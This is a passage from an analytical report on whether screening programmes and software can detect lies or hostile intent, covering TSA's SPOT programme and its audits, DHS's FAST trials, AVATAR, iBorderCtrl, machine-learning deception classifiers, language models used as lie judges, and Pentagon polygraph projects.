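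GAO replied that the research it had reviewed did include high-stakes lies, such as those in a police interview with an accused murderer. This weakens the department's objection but does not refute it, because murder suspects under interrogation also differ from passengers in a queue. Cotton himself accepts that research on high-stakes lies is at an early stage. That is a reason to doubt that the 54 percent figure applies exactly to SPOT, but it is not evidence that SPOT's figure is higher.

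The department also said that SPOT officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, then sent people for more screening, and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. In support, it quoted the National Research Council's 2008 review, which found the scientific evidence strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and "nonexistent for highly complex states". The quotation in the department's letter ends there and does not include the council's example of a highly complex state, which GAO points out was terrorist intent.

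Detecting fear is a more modest goal, but it makes the programme harder to justify as a way of finding attackers, because many innocent passengers are also afraid. The department added that talking to passengers was a large part of the officers' work and that GAO had ignored research on verbal signs of lying. GAO replied that officers interviewed passengers after selecting them for a search, and that passengers did not have to answer. The department's point has some merit, because better questioning might improve the decision to call the police, though not the earlier decision about whom to search.

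Another defence relied on a report from the research organisation RAND. In *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts*, Davis, Perry and colleagues (2013) saw both current value and unrealised potential in using behavioural indicators to detect attacks. But they used the term much more broadly than TSA did. Their indicators included patterns in people's communications, online activity and mobile phone locations, as the GAO director Stephen Lord explained to Congress in *Aviation Security* (2013). They also discussed frame-by-frame analysis of micro-expressions, which takes hours of work for seconds of video. They could not judge SPOT itself because too little information about it was public. Their report supports combining many kinds of information, with people and computers working together, but it does not support having officers watch a queue and score people with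 a points system.

Cotton also says that SPOT deters attackers and is flexible, since officers can look for a person with bad intentions whatever the weapon. These would be advantages if officers could recognise such a person. Cotton concedes that TSA had poor hiring practices, inconsistent training and no adequate measures of performance, and he recommends using people trained in undercover work to test the officers.

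### Complaints of profiling

TSA's rules prohibited officers from selecting passengers by race, ethnicity or religion. But vague signs can make discrimination hard to detect, because an officer can justify almost any choice by saying the passenger looked nervous. In a related trial that began in 2011, officers interviewed every passenger at a checkpoint. TSA reported that the ambiguity of many signs "leaves the door open for potential misuse or profiling".

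An officer may also discriminate without intending to. GAO cites a review by Vrij, Granhag and Porter, who found that behaviour natural in one culture can look suspicious to people from another. They also found that observers may mistake the nervousness of socially anxious people for deception.

Investigations at three airports reached different conclusions:

- At Newark, investigators concluded in 2010 that limited profiling had occurred, partly at one manager's direction. TSA fired the manager. Many officers there believed that making more referrals would help them win promotion.
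- At Honolulu, investigators found no evidence to support the allegations in 2011.
- At Boston, officers complained in 2012 that colleagues were choosing passengers by race or ethnicity to increase police referrals. The department's inspector general found no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

Five of the 25 officers in GAO's random sample said they had seen profiling at their airport, and the other 20 said they had not. Seven others contacted GAO to report it. GAO did not verify these accounts, and the programme's records could not show whether profiling had occurred because they did not include passengers' race. TSA later collected demographic data on about 1,200 referrals at 11 airports, but it stopped in October 2017 and never analysed the data, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

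Between October 2015 and February 2018, TSA received about 3,700 civil rights complaints about passenger screening. The office responsible reviewed 2,059 complaints, including some from other sources, and found signs of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066. These complaints covered checkpoint screening in general, so they do not show how many resulted from behaviour detection.

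### The 2017 audit

After the 2013 report, TSA cut the number of signs to 36 and looked for research to support them. The revised list included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. BuzzFeed also mentions throat clearing and carrying too much luggage.

TSA gave GAO 178 sources in support of the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of them provided valid evidence for the signs TSA cited them for.

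| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
| Reviews and other publications without original research | 21 |
| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound research that did not apply to the sign in question | 12 |
| Sound and applicable research | 3 |

The three usable sources supported eight signs, seven of them by only one source each. TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28. GAO's standard was strict, since it did not count literature reviews, which can summarise good research, and a lack of evidence does not prove that a sign is useless. But TSA had been selecting people for searches by their behaviour for a decade, and it had chosen these sources itself to show that the signs worked.

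### What remained after 2017

TSA had already started to shrink the programme, cutting the number of officers from about 3,100 to 2,600 after the 2013 audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. When the White House proposed eliminating the remaining officers in its 2018 budget, AFGE, a union representing TSA staff, objected that they were the only TSA officers monitoring the area between ticketing and check-in. Attackers had targeted that area at Brussels airport.

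In 2017 TSA ended the stand-alone programme, abolished the post of behaviour detection officer and moved the staff to ordinary screening. A 2016 law had required TSA to use these officers for regular passenger and baggage screening, and officials said the transfers would help with growing passenger numbers. The change was therefore not an admission that the method had failed.

TSA continued to use behaviour detection. GAO reports that by January 2019 TSA had trained 2,541 of its roughly 43,000 screeners to use the 36 signs, at 117 airports. That is slightly more than the roughly 2,400 officers BuzzFeed counted in 2017, but these screeners spent much of their time on other work. They completed a five-day course and 32 hours of supervised practice. They used the signs mainly when working with explosives-sniffing dogs, but also when screening airport and airline workers. An airport's security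 director could still order officers to use behaviour detection on its own.

Another TSA programme, Quiet Skies, worked differently, using a watchlist that selected people by what official documents called "risk-based, intelligence-driven rules". Harper (2025), in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, a critical statement to a Senate committee, notes that the government never disclosed those rules. Homeland Security closed Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying that officials had applied it inconsistently and used it to target political opponents and benefit allies (Bielby, 2025, *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program*). Its closure is therefore not evidence of whether the 36 behavioural signs work, or whether TSA still uses them.

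## Inferring hostile intent with remote sensors: FAST, AVATAR and iBorderCtrl

While TSA officers watched airport queues, the research branch of the Department of Homeland Security was trying to detect hostile intent automatically. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) programme aimed to put sensors at border crossings, transport hubs and large public events. A guard would question a visitor while the sensors measured her pulse, breathing and skin temperature from several feet away. Sharla Rausch, who directed the division responsible for FAST, told Defense Daily that the technology, unlike people, does not get tired or lose concentration.

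FAST's sister project, Project Hostile Intent, looked for signs of deception in silent video, and FAST's developers planned to add its facial analysis software to their own system. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the State University of New York at Buffalo tested Project Hostile Intent's technology on volunteers in 2006 and 2007. The department considered the technology validated in the laboratory, although it had received only a summary report on its accuracy and had no access to the data. In the planned airport trial, researchers would switch off the alert to the officer and run the software on the recordings afterwards. This was a sound choice, because an alert might change how the officer interviewed the passenger, and the researchers wanted to score the software against the interview's result.

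### The theory of malintent

FAST's developers hoped to detect malintent itself. The psychologists Daniel and Jennifer Martin theorised that it shows in a combination of cues from the heart, breathing, skin temperature and body movements.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, examined the programme in 2008. According to its report, *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), the developers searched earlier research for cues linked to malintent, then chose sensors that might read those cues from a distance. They had not yet published their analysis of that research. In a study of 40 native Arabic-speaking men, Aikins, Martin and Morgan (2010) linked an intention to deceive with changes in respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the normal speeding and slowing of the heart as a person breathes. The study provides some evidence about deception, but none about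 plans to hurt anyone.

Each cue is ambiguous, and combining several helps only if they are ambiguous in different ways. A passenger who is terrified of flying may have a fast pulse, quick breathing and a change in skin temperature at the same time. Three sensors will measure her arousal more precisely than one, but they will not reveal its cause.

In the finished system, an algorithm would combine the readings and recommend whether to send a person for secondary screening. An officer there would ask more questions and might use more sensors. In 2008 the analysis still took about a minute per person and needed human help.

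### The 2008 trial

The first public trial took place at an equestrian centre in Maryland, where 140 paid volunteers went through a mobile laboratory one at a time. They knew only that they were taking part in a security demonstration. A thermal camera recorded each volunteer's face while an officer asked questions, and a laser device measured small movements of the face and neck to track pulse and breathing.

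According to Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, the researchers assigned each volunteer to one of three conditions: no malintent, malintent without a device, or malintent with a "disruptive device" to smuggle past the sensors. Staff sent volunteers for more intensive questioning if their readings matched the algorithm's pattern for malintent. A department spokesman said the system was 78 percent accurate at detecting malintent and 80 percent at detecting deception.

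These figures leave out the size of each group and the share of innocent volunteers whom the system flagged, so they don't show whether the test was useful. If 30 of the 140 volunteers had malintent, a machine that never flagged anybody would be 79 percent accurate. If half of them had it and the error rate was the same in both groups, a flag would multiply the odds of malintent by about 3.5. That would match the median laboratory polygraph study without physical contact, which would be a real achievement, but nearly all the flags at an actual checkpoint would still be false alarms.

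The developers also used the volunteers' data to create baselines for judging the sensors and algorithms. If they tuned the algorithm on the same people they tested it on, its accuracy would probably be lower for new people.

Later figures were also unclear. By 2010 the programme had tested more than 800 people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2011) later obtained a fact sheet that put the programme's accuracy at "up to 81 percent". But that result came from laboratory tests with sensors attached to the body, and "up to" suggests it was the best of several results.

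### Volunteers with no hostile intent

The guards' employers had paid the volunteer in Maryland to carry a disruptive device past the guards. He had to hide the device and remember his task, and he may have been nervous about performing it well. FAST could have detected any of these. He did not want to hurt anyone, so calling his condition "malintent" assumes premise 1, that hostile intent produces a distinctive inner state, without testing it.

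Comparing results across the three conditions could have helped to separate these explanations. If the system flagged the smugglers but not the volunteers who had malintent without a device, it was probably detecting the strain of hiding something, and a traveller with undeclared cash would look much like a bomber to the system. The overall accuracy figure does not show the results for each condition.

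The innocent volunteers were also unrealistic, because they had no flight to miss and little to fear from the officer. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist quoted by Weinberger in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S*, said that even an iris scan or fingerprint check at immigration raises the heart rate of most legitimate travellers. The false positive rate could therefore be much higher at a real border than in a test in a Maryland trailer.

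The high-stakes argument that the department used to defend SPOT also applies here. Ekman, who advised the department on FAST, opposes testing deception detection with people playing terrorists because they face lower stakes. He may be right that actors feel different emotions, but then a good result with actors would be no better evidence about terrorists than a bad one.

Keller-McNulty and colleagues proposed trials with people who had real secrets or plans. One would randomly assign airport travellers to a new deception test or the usual screening, then compare how many smugglers each method found. Another would hide passive sensors in convenience stores, which had about 40,000 robberies a year in the United States. Investigators would analyse the recordings without knowing what each customer went on to do.

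The second proposal is the closest anyone has come to a practical test of premise 1, because a robber walking into a shop has formed his own plan to commit a crime. But the researchers would count a robber who lost his nerve as innocent, and the sensors would record thousands of shoppers without their consent. A robber's feelings may also be quite different from a suicide bomber's.

### The 2011 field test

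In early 2011, FAST's developers tested the system at a large venue in the north-eastern United States. Officials said the venue was not an airport but would not identify it. Solomon described the trial as a test on the public, and EPIC feared that the department was collecting data from people who had not agreed to it.

The planning documents that EPIC obtained describe a more conventional experiment. Draper Laboratory, the main research contractor, wanted to recruit 100 to 200 people, preferably with food service experience, who would believe they were being paid to work at a one-day VIP event. They would sign consent forms on a first visit. On a second visit, researchers would assign them to a malintent or no-malintent group, and guards would screen them. By late January, more than 285 people had phoned. An organiser wrote that most of those interviewed assumed they would be working at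 the venue when they returned, although nobody had told them so.

This cover story may have made the test more realistic, since someone who expects to start a job has a reason to care about getting past the guard. But the researchers decided who had malintent, and the department blacked out their instructions to that group. The setting was also not much like a busy entrance. The sensors stood in a passageway with cinder-block walls, where installers had added a white testing area and extra lights.

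The test ended in March 2011. Officials told Weinberger in May that they were still analysing the results, and according to EPIC, DHS refused to release them. DHS's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Impact Assessments* lists an assessment of FAST that the department's civil rights office completed in December 2011. Only the executive summary is public.

San Antonio Current's *Homeland Security to test thought crime detection to weed out malintents* reports that the department was still planning further trials, which would be closed tests with volunteers at large events, transit hubs and border crossings. It also mentions research on "passive stimuli", such as sounds or pictures, that might provoke a reaction from someone with malintent. This resembles the concealed information test but lacks its main safeguard, since a picture of a known terrorist could startle anyone who follows the news.

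EPIC noticed new contracts related to FAST in 2014 and sued for the records the following year. The programme seems to have faded after that, without a published field result that could show whether it worked.

### What the JASON panel found

In 2010 the Pentagon refused to release the JASON report. It released the report only in February 2021, after a decade-long appeal, according to a summary by Aftergood (2021) that is also called *Quest for Truth*.

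The first question was whether remote sensors could measure the body at all. In one set of experiments, researchers pointed a laser at the skin over the heart or the main artery in the neck, from one or two metres away. The heart rates closely matched those from an electrocardiogram, which uses electrodes on the skin. But the volunteers lay still with reflective strips on their bodies. The software also used the electrocardiogram to find each heartbeat in the laser signal, so the comparison was partly circular.

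Thermal cameras gave more encouraging results with 34 people at rest, though the camera had to be within a few feet and an analyst had to mark the artery by hand. Keller-McNulty and colleagues thought that a heart rate accurate to the nearest ten beats per minute might still be useful. They advised researchers to stop trying to measure variations between heartbeats remotely, because the signal would be too noisy. This was a problem for the theory of malintent, because the 2010 study of Arabic-speaking men relied on such a variation.

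Even an accurate reading would need a baseline, and a checkpoint has no record of a stranger's resting pulse. A pulse of 72 is normal for most adults at rest, but it could be a sign of stress in an athlete whose resting pulse is below 50.

The panel also examined research that used thermal cameras to detect lies. In one of the most detailed studies, Tsiamyrtzis and colleagues reported 87.2 percent accuracy from changes in temperature around the eyes. They reached this figure only after filtering rapid fluctuations out of the data. The panel's reanalysis implies the following counts:

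| | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 24 deceptive people | 13 | 21 |
| 15 truthful people | 9 | 13 |
| All 39 | 22 (56 percent) | 34 (87 percent) |

Filtering is a normal way to remove noise, and the improvement may be real. But the study gave no reason for using this filter, and choosing one after seeing the data can inflate the result. To find out whether the improvement is real, researchers would need to fix the filter in advance and test it on new people.

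FAST's developers also planned to analyse voice pitch. A study of 319 people in jail had already tested two commercial voice systems, using drug tests to establish who was lying about recent drug use. One system detected 20 percent of the liars and wrongly flagged about five truthful people for every liar it caught. The other detected 8 percent and wrongly flagged about 14 truthful people for every liar it caught. The FAST team knew that commercial systems did not work and was developing its own. Keller-McNulty and colleagues remarked that a fake device would be cheaper and might also scare people into telling the truth.

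The panel heard an idea, drawn from a method of informal interviewing, for measuring how stress changes during a conversation. An innocent traveller may become tense when an officer approaches and relax once the officer turns out to be friendly. An attacker should become increasingly tense, because the officer stands between him and his target. This addresses the problem of frightened innocent people better than a single pulse reading does. But the panel found no evidence that the two patterns exist or that officers can recognise them. It also worried that the method would pick out the least professional attackers and miss the most dangerous.

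The panel found no compelling evidence for monitoring physiological signals remotely in real operations, and no scientific evidence that anyone could detect or infer "future behavior, including intent". Cameras and software have improved greatly since 2008, so the finding on remote monitoring may be out of date, but better sensors do not affect the finding on intent.

### AVATAR

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) also used remote sensors, but it replaced the officer who asks the questions with an animated face on a kiosk. Researchers at the University of Arizona built the kiosk, which records travellers' responses with a microphone, camera and eye tracker. Every traveller hears the same questions in the same voice. This removes one source of inconsistency, because a human officer may speak more sharply to someone he already suspects.

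The developers tried the kiosk at the border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, and at Bucharest airport. Such trials can show that travellers are able to use the machine, but not which travellers lied. To test lie detection, Elkins, Derrick and Gariup ran an experiment with a few dozen European border guards, some of whom posed as impostors with false documents. In 2012 they reported identifying the impostors from eye movements and voice with more than 90 percent accuracy.

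With so few people, the true error rates could be much higher. In 2018, Elkins gave CNBC a more modest estimate of AVATAR's success rate, 60 to 75 percent and sometimes as high as 80. The guards were also acting, as the FAST volunteers had been, and they were hiding a false identity, which doesn't necessarily indicate hostile intent. Many people who travel on false papers are trying to find work or safety.

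### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on a similar project, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019. It asked travellers to register at home before their journey. An animated border guard questioned them through a webcam while software looked for small facial movements that its developers associated with lying. The system combined the result with document and biometric checks into a risk score, which an officer would see when the traveller reached the border. The partners planned pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

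*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the main test of the lie detector. About 30 volunteers answered questions about a suitcase, some truthfully and some not. The software was right roughly three quarters of the time for both liars and truth-tellers. Reporting both figures was an improvement on FAST. At those rates, a flag would multiply the odds that someone was lying by about three. But the sample was too small to establish either figure precisely, and the liars had again been told to lie.

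A journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the software classified four of her answers as false. This result is consistent with an error rate of one in four, but a test on one person cannot establish the rate.

The project's defenders stressed that the lie detector was only one component and that a human officer would make the decision. FAST's manager, Robert Burns, likewise called his system a "decision aid". An officer who can overrule a score may prevent some of the system's mistakes, but he may also interpret a traveller's answers less charitably after seeing a high score. To test the defence, researchers would need to compare how many mistakes officers make with and without the scores.

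Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, including the project's ethical and legal evaluations. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the partners' commercial interests, and he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, holding that the agency could protect details of the technology but could not withhold general discussion of ethics and law on that ground. Breyer appealed for wider disclosure, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Neither court decided whether the lie detector worked or whether border guards could lawfully use it, because the case concerned access to documents.

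## What machine learning changes and what it leaves unsolved

FAST, AVATAR and iBorderCtrl all used software to turn sensor readings into a score, and a defender of intent screening could say that much better software is now available. A machine-learning program adjusts itself until it fits a set of examples, rather than following rules that a programmer has written, so it can use patterns that nobody has noticed.

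### Which premises it helps

The clearest benefit of machine learning is consistency. The interpreters in Szucko and Kleinmuntz's study disagreed widely about the same polygraph charts. A program with a fixed threshold gives the same chart the same score every time, and that score need not depend on what the police think of the suspect.

Cameras can also replace some of the sensors attached to the body. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face, and software can estimate the pulse from these changes. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, warn that most methods become significantly less accurate with unfamiliar lighting, cameras, skin tones or head movements. Engineers can at least measure this problem by comparing the camera's pulse estimates with electrocardiogram readings from many different people. Consistent scoring and contactless measurement both support premise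 4, that an observer or instrument reads the sign consistently in the field.

Software can also combine many weak cues. Suppose five signs of lying each have a likelihood ratio of 1.3, too low to be of much use alone. If the signs are independent among liars and among honest people, the ratios multiply. Showing all five then multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, slightly more than failing a polygraph test does in the median laboratory study. But if all five signs come from the same arousal, as FAST's readings might, the factor stays close to 1.3. A well-trained program will account for the overlap, but it cannot turn the signs into independent evidence.

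Machine learning does little to support premise 3, that other causes seldom produce the same sign. A program might find a subtle difference between the body of a frightened bomber and that of a frightened tourist, but it would need correctly labelled recordings of both, and developers train their programs on volunteers, defendants and game-show contestants. Better software also cannot make premise 1 true, that hostile intent produces a distinctive inner state. If an attacker's plan has no effect on his body at the checkpoint, no program can detect it there.

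### How developers train a deception classifier

A deception classifier is a program that sorts statements or recordings into lies and truths. Developers collect recordings, label each one, and convert it into numbers that describe features such as muscle movements, gaze and pitch of voice. During training, the program repeatedly classifies the recordings and adjusts its internal settings to reduce mismatches with the labels. The developers then test it on recordings they held back from training.

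The program can only be as good as the labels it learns from. One widely used collection, Real-life Trials, contains 121 clips of 56 defendants and witnesses. According to Zhu and colleagues, its compilers used guilty verdicts, not-guilty verdicts and exonerations to label the clips deceptive or truthful. Some of these labels may be wrong, because juries make mistakes and a guilty defendant may answer most questions truthfully.

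When clips are labelled by verdict, all of a defendant's clips tend to get the same label. If some of his clips are in the training data and others are in the test data, a program that has learned to recognise his face can label the test clips correctly without detecting any lies. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a person's clips in either the training data or the test data.

Laboratory collections have reliable labels, but the participants have little at stake. In the Miami University Deception Detection Database, 80 people described someone they liked or disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes not. In Bag-of-Lies, 35 people described pictures and chose when to lie. Game shows provide livelier lies, but collections made from them often have an unbalanced mix of lies and truths. In one from a game on *The Tonight Show*, 862 of the 1,049 statements are lies, so a program that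 called every statement a lie would be 82 percent accurate.

A program may also learn to recognise where a clip was recorded. If the exonerated people in a collection mostly spoke in television studios and the convicted ones in courtrooms, a program could score well by recognising courtrooms. Testing it on clips held back from the same collection would not expose the problem, because the same shortcut would work on them. To detect it, researchers have to test the program on a different collection.

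### What happens on a new dataset

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of test in *DecepGPT*, named after their program, which adapts a language model that takes in video and sound. One of their test collections, DOLOS, has 1,675 short clips of 213 people on a British comedy game show. For the within-dataset test, they trained DecepGPT on two thirds of the clips and tested it on the remaining third, rotating which third they held out. For the cross-dataset test, they trained it only on Bag-of-Lies and the Miami database, then tested it on DOLOS. They did the same with two older programs, PECL and LieNet.

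| Program | Trained on the game show | Trained on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DecepGPT | 73.2 percent correct | 63.5 percent correct |
| PECL | 64.8 percent correct | 54.5 percent correct |
| LieNet | 56.5 percent correct | 54.4 percent correct |
| Calling every clip a lie | 53.7 percent correct | 53.7 percent correct |

DecepGPT lost half of its advantage over simply calling every clip a lie, and PECL lost nearly all of its own. PECL's other published scores suggest that, after training on the laboratory clips, it called nearly every clip from the show a lie. Part of the drop may come from smaller training sets, since the two laboratory collections total 645 clips and two thirds of the game show has about 1,100. But an agency that bought such a program would face a similar problem, because it would have few labelled recordings of its own travellers or staff.

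When Huang and colleagues tested DecepGPT on the laboratory collections, its accuracy fell by only about four percentage points if it had been trained on other datasets, but it started at just 61 to 63 percent.

The DecepGPT researchers also gathered clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, in which one contestant really has a certain job and two others pretend to have it. DecepGPT's accuracy averaged 62.6 percent when they trained and tested it on the same country, and 57.7 percent when they tested it on a different one. They treat this small drop as a sign that the program generalises well. But two thirds of the contestants are lying, so if the test clips had the same mix, calling everyone a liar would have been more accurate, at 66.7 percent.

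DecepGPT also writes a report listing the cues behind each verdict. This is better than a score alone because an investigator can replay the video and check whether, for example, the person in it looked away. The investigator still has to decide whether looking away means that the person lied.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2026 contest, organised by Zhu and colleagues, that tested how well lie detection carries over between datasets. Eighteen teams entered, and the winner reached 71 percent. Its program turned measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions, which a language model then interpreted. The next two teams reached only about 57 percent, and their very low scores on a second measure suggest that their programs gave almost every clip the same answer. The winning method may be an advance, but it needs testing on more datasets, especially ones where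 people have more at stake than a game when they lie.

### Language models as judges of lies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can classify statements as honest or deceptive without special training in lie detection. As with any test, a single accuracy figure may not show how often they wrongly label honest people as deceptive.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge whether people in recordings were lying, across 12 experiments. In one experiment, the model correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies and 19.5 percent of truths, according to the university news release *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025). Because it also classified 80.5 percent of truths as lies, its lie classifications were almost worthless as evidence.

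The model did not always lean towards suspicion. It judged most statements about friends to be true, and was most accurate on these, at 57.7 percent. On one set of interviews, human judges are right more than 70 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when the mix of honest and dishonest people was realistic. If most of those interviewees were honest, a judge who suspected nearly everyone would usually be wrong. Telling the model to judge as a particular kind of person, such as an FBI agent or a student, made no meaningful difference.

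More advanced models can do better. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, correctly identified 75 percent of the fakes and 74 percent of the genuine reviews. At those rates, a "fake" verdict from o3 would nearly triple the odds that a review was fake. But with a more neutral prompt, o3 caught only 59 percent of the fakes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the more successful prompt, called 93 percent of all reviews truthful.

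The largest of these tests is Markowitz and Levine's *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). They gave four models 700 written statements from five collections, along with the principles of one of seven theories of deception in each run. In half the runs they also supplied relevant passages from research on the theory, but these made no difference to accuracy. Of the 39,200 judgements, 54.6 percent were correct, about the same as for people.

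| Judge | Lies correct | Truths correct | Likelihood ratio of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one 2025 experiment | 85.8 percent | 19.5 percent | 1.1 |
| o3 on hotel reviews, neutral prompt | 59 percent | 75 percent | 2.4 |
| o3 on hotel reviews, best prompt | 75 percent | 74 percent | 2.9 |
| Four models, 2026, without research passages | 43.8 percent | 62.1 percent | 1.2 |
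| Four models, 2026, verifiability approach | 78.3 percent | 39.4 percent | 1.3 |
| Four models, 2026, truth-default theory | 12.8 percent | 88.7 percent | 1.1 |

The theories mostly changed how often the models labelled statements as lies, and neither theory made that label much better evidence of lying. According to the verifiability approach, liars avoid details that someone could check, and models guided by it labelled about two thirds of the statements as lies. Levine's truth-default theory holds that most people are honest and that we normally believe them, and models guided by it labelled 88 percent of the statements as true.

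Truth-default theory still had the second-highest accuracy of the seven, at 57.9 percent, but a judge who believed everyone would have been right 59.4 percent of the time, because 416 of the study's 700 statements were true.

Hotel reviews also seem unusually easy to judge. Without research passages to consult, models that used rich detail as a sign of honesty correctly judged 71 percent of the reviews but 52 percent of the statements about friends. Markowitz and Levine cite another study, by Miah and colleagues, in which accuracy was nearly 80 percent on courtroom clips but barely better than chance on reviews and statements about friends. The courtroom clips include the much-publicised trial of Jodi Arias. A model whose training data covered such a case could use the verdict without detecting any lies.

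These studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, though size alone does not seem to be enough. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of written lies in several languages, found that larger models were not notably more accurate. Even a better model cannot extract information that a statement does not contain.

An attacker at a checkpoint can be hard for a model to detect because nearly all of his story may be true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested this kind of lie, in which a person changes only part of an honest account. The best model, after training on similar statements, was 64 percent accurate. An existing deception model, applied without further training, caught 35 percent of the deceptive statements and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the truthful ones.

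### EyeDetect and the Pentagon's evaluation

EyeDetect, an automated test made by the Utah company Converus, uses an infrared camera to record small changes in a person's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen. An algorithm converts these measurements into a credibility score. The test is based on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth.

Measuring mental effort avoids some of the problems with measuring arousal, but effort is ambiguous too. Ewout Meijer, the psychologist who led the experiment on groups planning mock attacks, told The Intercept that if someone asks what you did exactly a year ago, inventing an answer is probably easier than remembering. An honest job applicant may have to think hard about whether she has ever had an unauthorised foreign contact, while a spy may have rehearsed his answer.

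Converus claims 90 percent accuracy for EyeDetect+, a version that adds polygraph measures such as heart rate. Converus executive Russ Warner told The Intercept that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. Similar eye responses do not guarantee similar accuracy, however, and researchers can measure accuracy in the field only if they know who lied.

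Warner also argues that the test could not tell liars from truthful people at all if bodily changes were unrelated to deception. That is right, but a real correlation can still be too weak to base hiring decisions on. In 2020 a member of the company's advisory board said he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until other researchers had replicated the results, most of which came from one laboratory.

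The Pentagon has been evaluating the method for several years. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, operational tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency had begun by 2022 and gave mixed results. Officials then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023. Texas A&M University was next to run trials, using questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border and a different population from the Oak Ridge studies.

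Testing on a new population was a sensible response to mixed results, because a new algorithm can easily overfit to the people whose data was used to develop it. "Mixed results" is hard to interpret without error rates. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 still included plans for more data collection but no new money for the project. Warner says federal rules currently forbid agencies from using any credibility test except the polygraph.

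### Polygraph+

The Pentagon's larger project is Polygraph+, also called Polygraph Next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks on federal staff, has asked for $30.3 million for it over five years. Stanciuc reports that this includes $6.42 million for 2027, and that Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. The plan covers "standoff sensing", which measures the body without an attached device, and automated scoring with machine learning. Officials intend to use the tools to vet staff and find insider threats.

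The Army tried something similar with RED-FLAG, a project meant to work as a remote polygraph. A drawing in its 2009 patent shows equipment hidden in another room to monitor the pores of unsuspecting people. The project never left development, according to The Intercept (2015).

Two companies began building prototypes for Polygraph+ in 2023. Presage Technologies measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, while Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial temperature and pore activity. According to the Potomac Officers Club, universities were to evaluate the prototypes against healthcare industry standards and the department's rules for AI. These checks are worthwhile, but a camera that measures pulse to a medical standard can still be useless for detecting lies.

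The original call for proposals, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, has the same weakness. It was for contactless sensors "validated against current CA measures", where CA means credibility assessment, chiefly by polygraph. A camera that reproduced every reading of an attached polygraph would pass this comparison and still make all the polygraph's mistakes. The call was also for automated scoring that outperforms current methods, but developers can show that it does only if they know who lied.

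In July 2026 the Pentagon was still preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements. In October, Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the agency had narrowed its account of the work. The agency says its research on modernising the polygraph does not include generative AI, large language models, facial action coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis, though it will keep monitoring these technologies for possible later use.

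These exclusions are reasonable because they cover several of the methods with the weakest evidence, but they leave standoff sensing and automated scoring in place. The agency also did not address other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

### What a convincing validation would need

Meijer compares security technology unfavourably with medicine, where the best evidence comes from randomised, double-blind trials. He finds it strange that security firms win government contracts without similar evidence, given that lives may depend on their products.

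A comparable trial is possible for some uses. Suppose a government wants to use a customs post to test a company's claim that its cameras can pick out travellers who are hiding something. Before the trial, the developers fix the software and its threshold and publish how they will analyse the results, which is called preregistration. This rules out the after-the-fact filtering that may have inflated the thermal-camera result.

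The system then scores every traveller without showing anyone the result, and officers thoroughly search a random sample. The searches establish, independently of the system, who was carrying contraband, though officers may miss some. The stakes are also real, because the smugglers chose to smuggle and could go to prison.

Such a trial would have to be large. If one traveller in 200 is carrying contraband, officers would need to search about 20,000 travellers at random to find 100 smugglers. That would be enough to estimate the system's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points and its false positive rate to within one. The trial would be expensive, but the flawed study of the SPOT programme included more than 71,000 random searches.

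The government would next repeat the trial at another post, with travellers of different nationalities and without retraining the software. It would publish how many smugglers and how many innocent travellers the system flagged, cleared or could not score, with separate error rates for groups that the system might treat differently. Independent researchers should run both trials, since the developers have an interest in the outcome.

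A good result in a test on smugglers would show that the system can find smugglers, but not that it can find attackers, who are too rare to test in this way and may feel quite different. A bad result would be more informative, because smugglers have something to hide and good reason to fear the officer in front of them. If the system could not detect them, there would be little reason to think it could detect a calm attacker.

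## Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

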